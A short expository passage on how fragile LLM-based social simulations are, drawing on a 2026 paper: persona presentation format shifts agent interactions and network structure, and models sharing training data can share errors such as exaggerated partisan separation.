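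The form of a persona can matter as much as its content. Besides the cooperation game described earlier, Ye and colleagues tested a simulated echo chamber with 30 runs per condition, mainly on GPT-5.2, and repeated their experiments with three other models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that changing how a persona is presented altered which agents interacted and, for some models, the structure of the whole network. The size of the effect differed so much between models that Ye and colleagues treat this variation as a separate source of fragility. A homophily score from a single persona format may therefore not hold after a format change that would seem trivial to a reader.

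Passing such a check is not by itself evidence of realism, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* calls for separate comparisons with human behaviour. Models learn from much of the same text and can share the same errors. For example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both wrongly separated Democrats from Republicans almost completely in Chang and colleagues' friendship networks.
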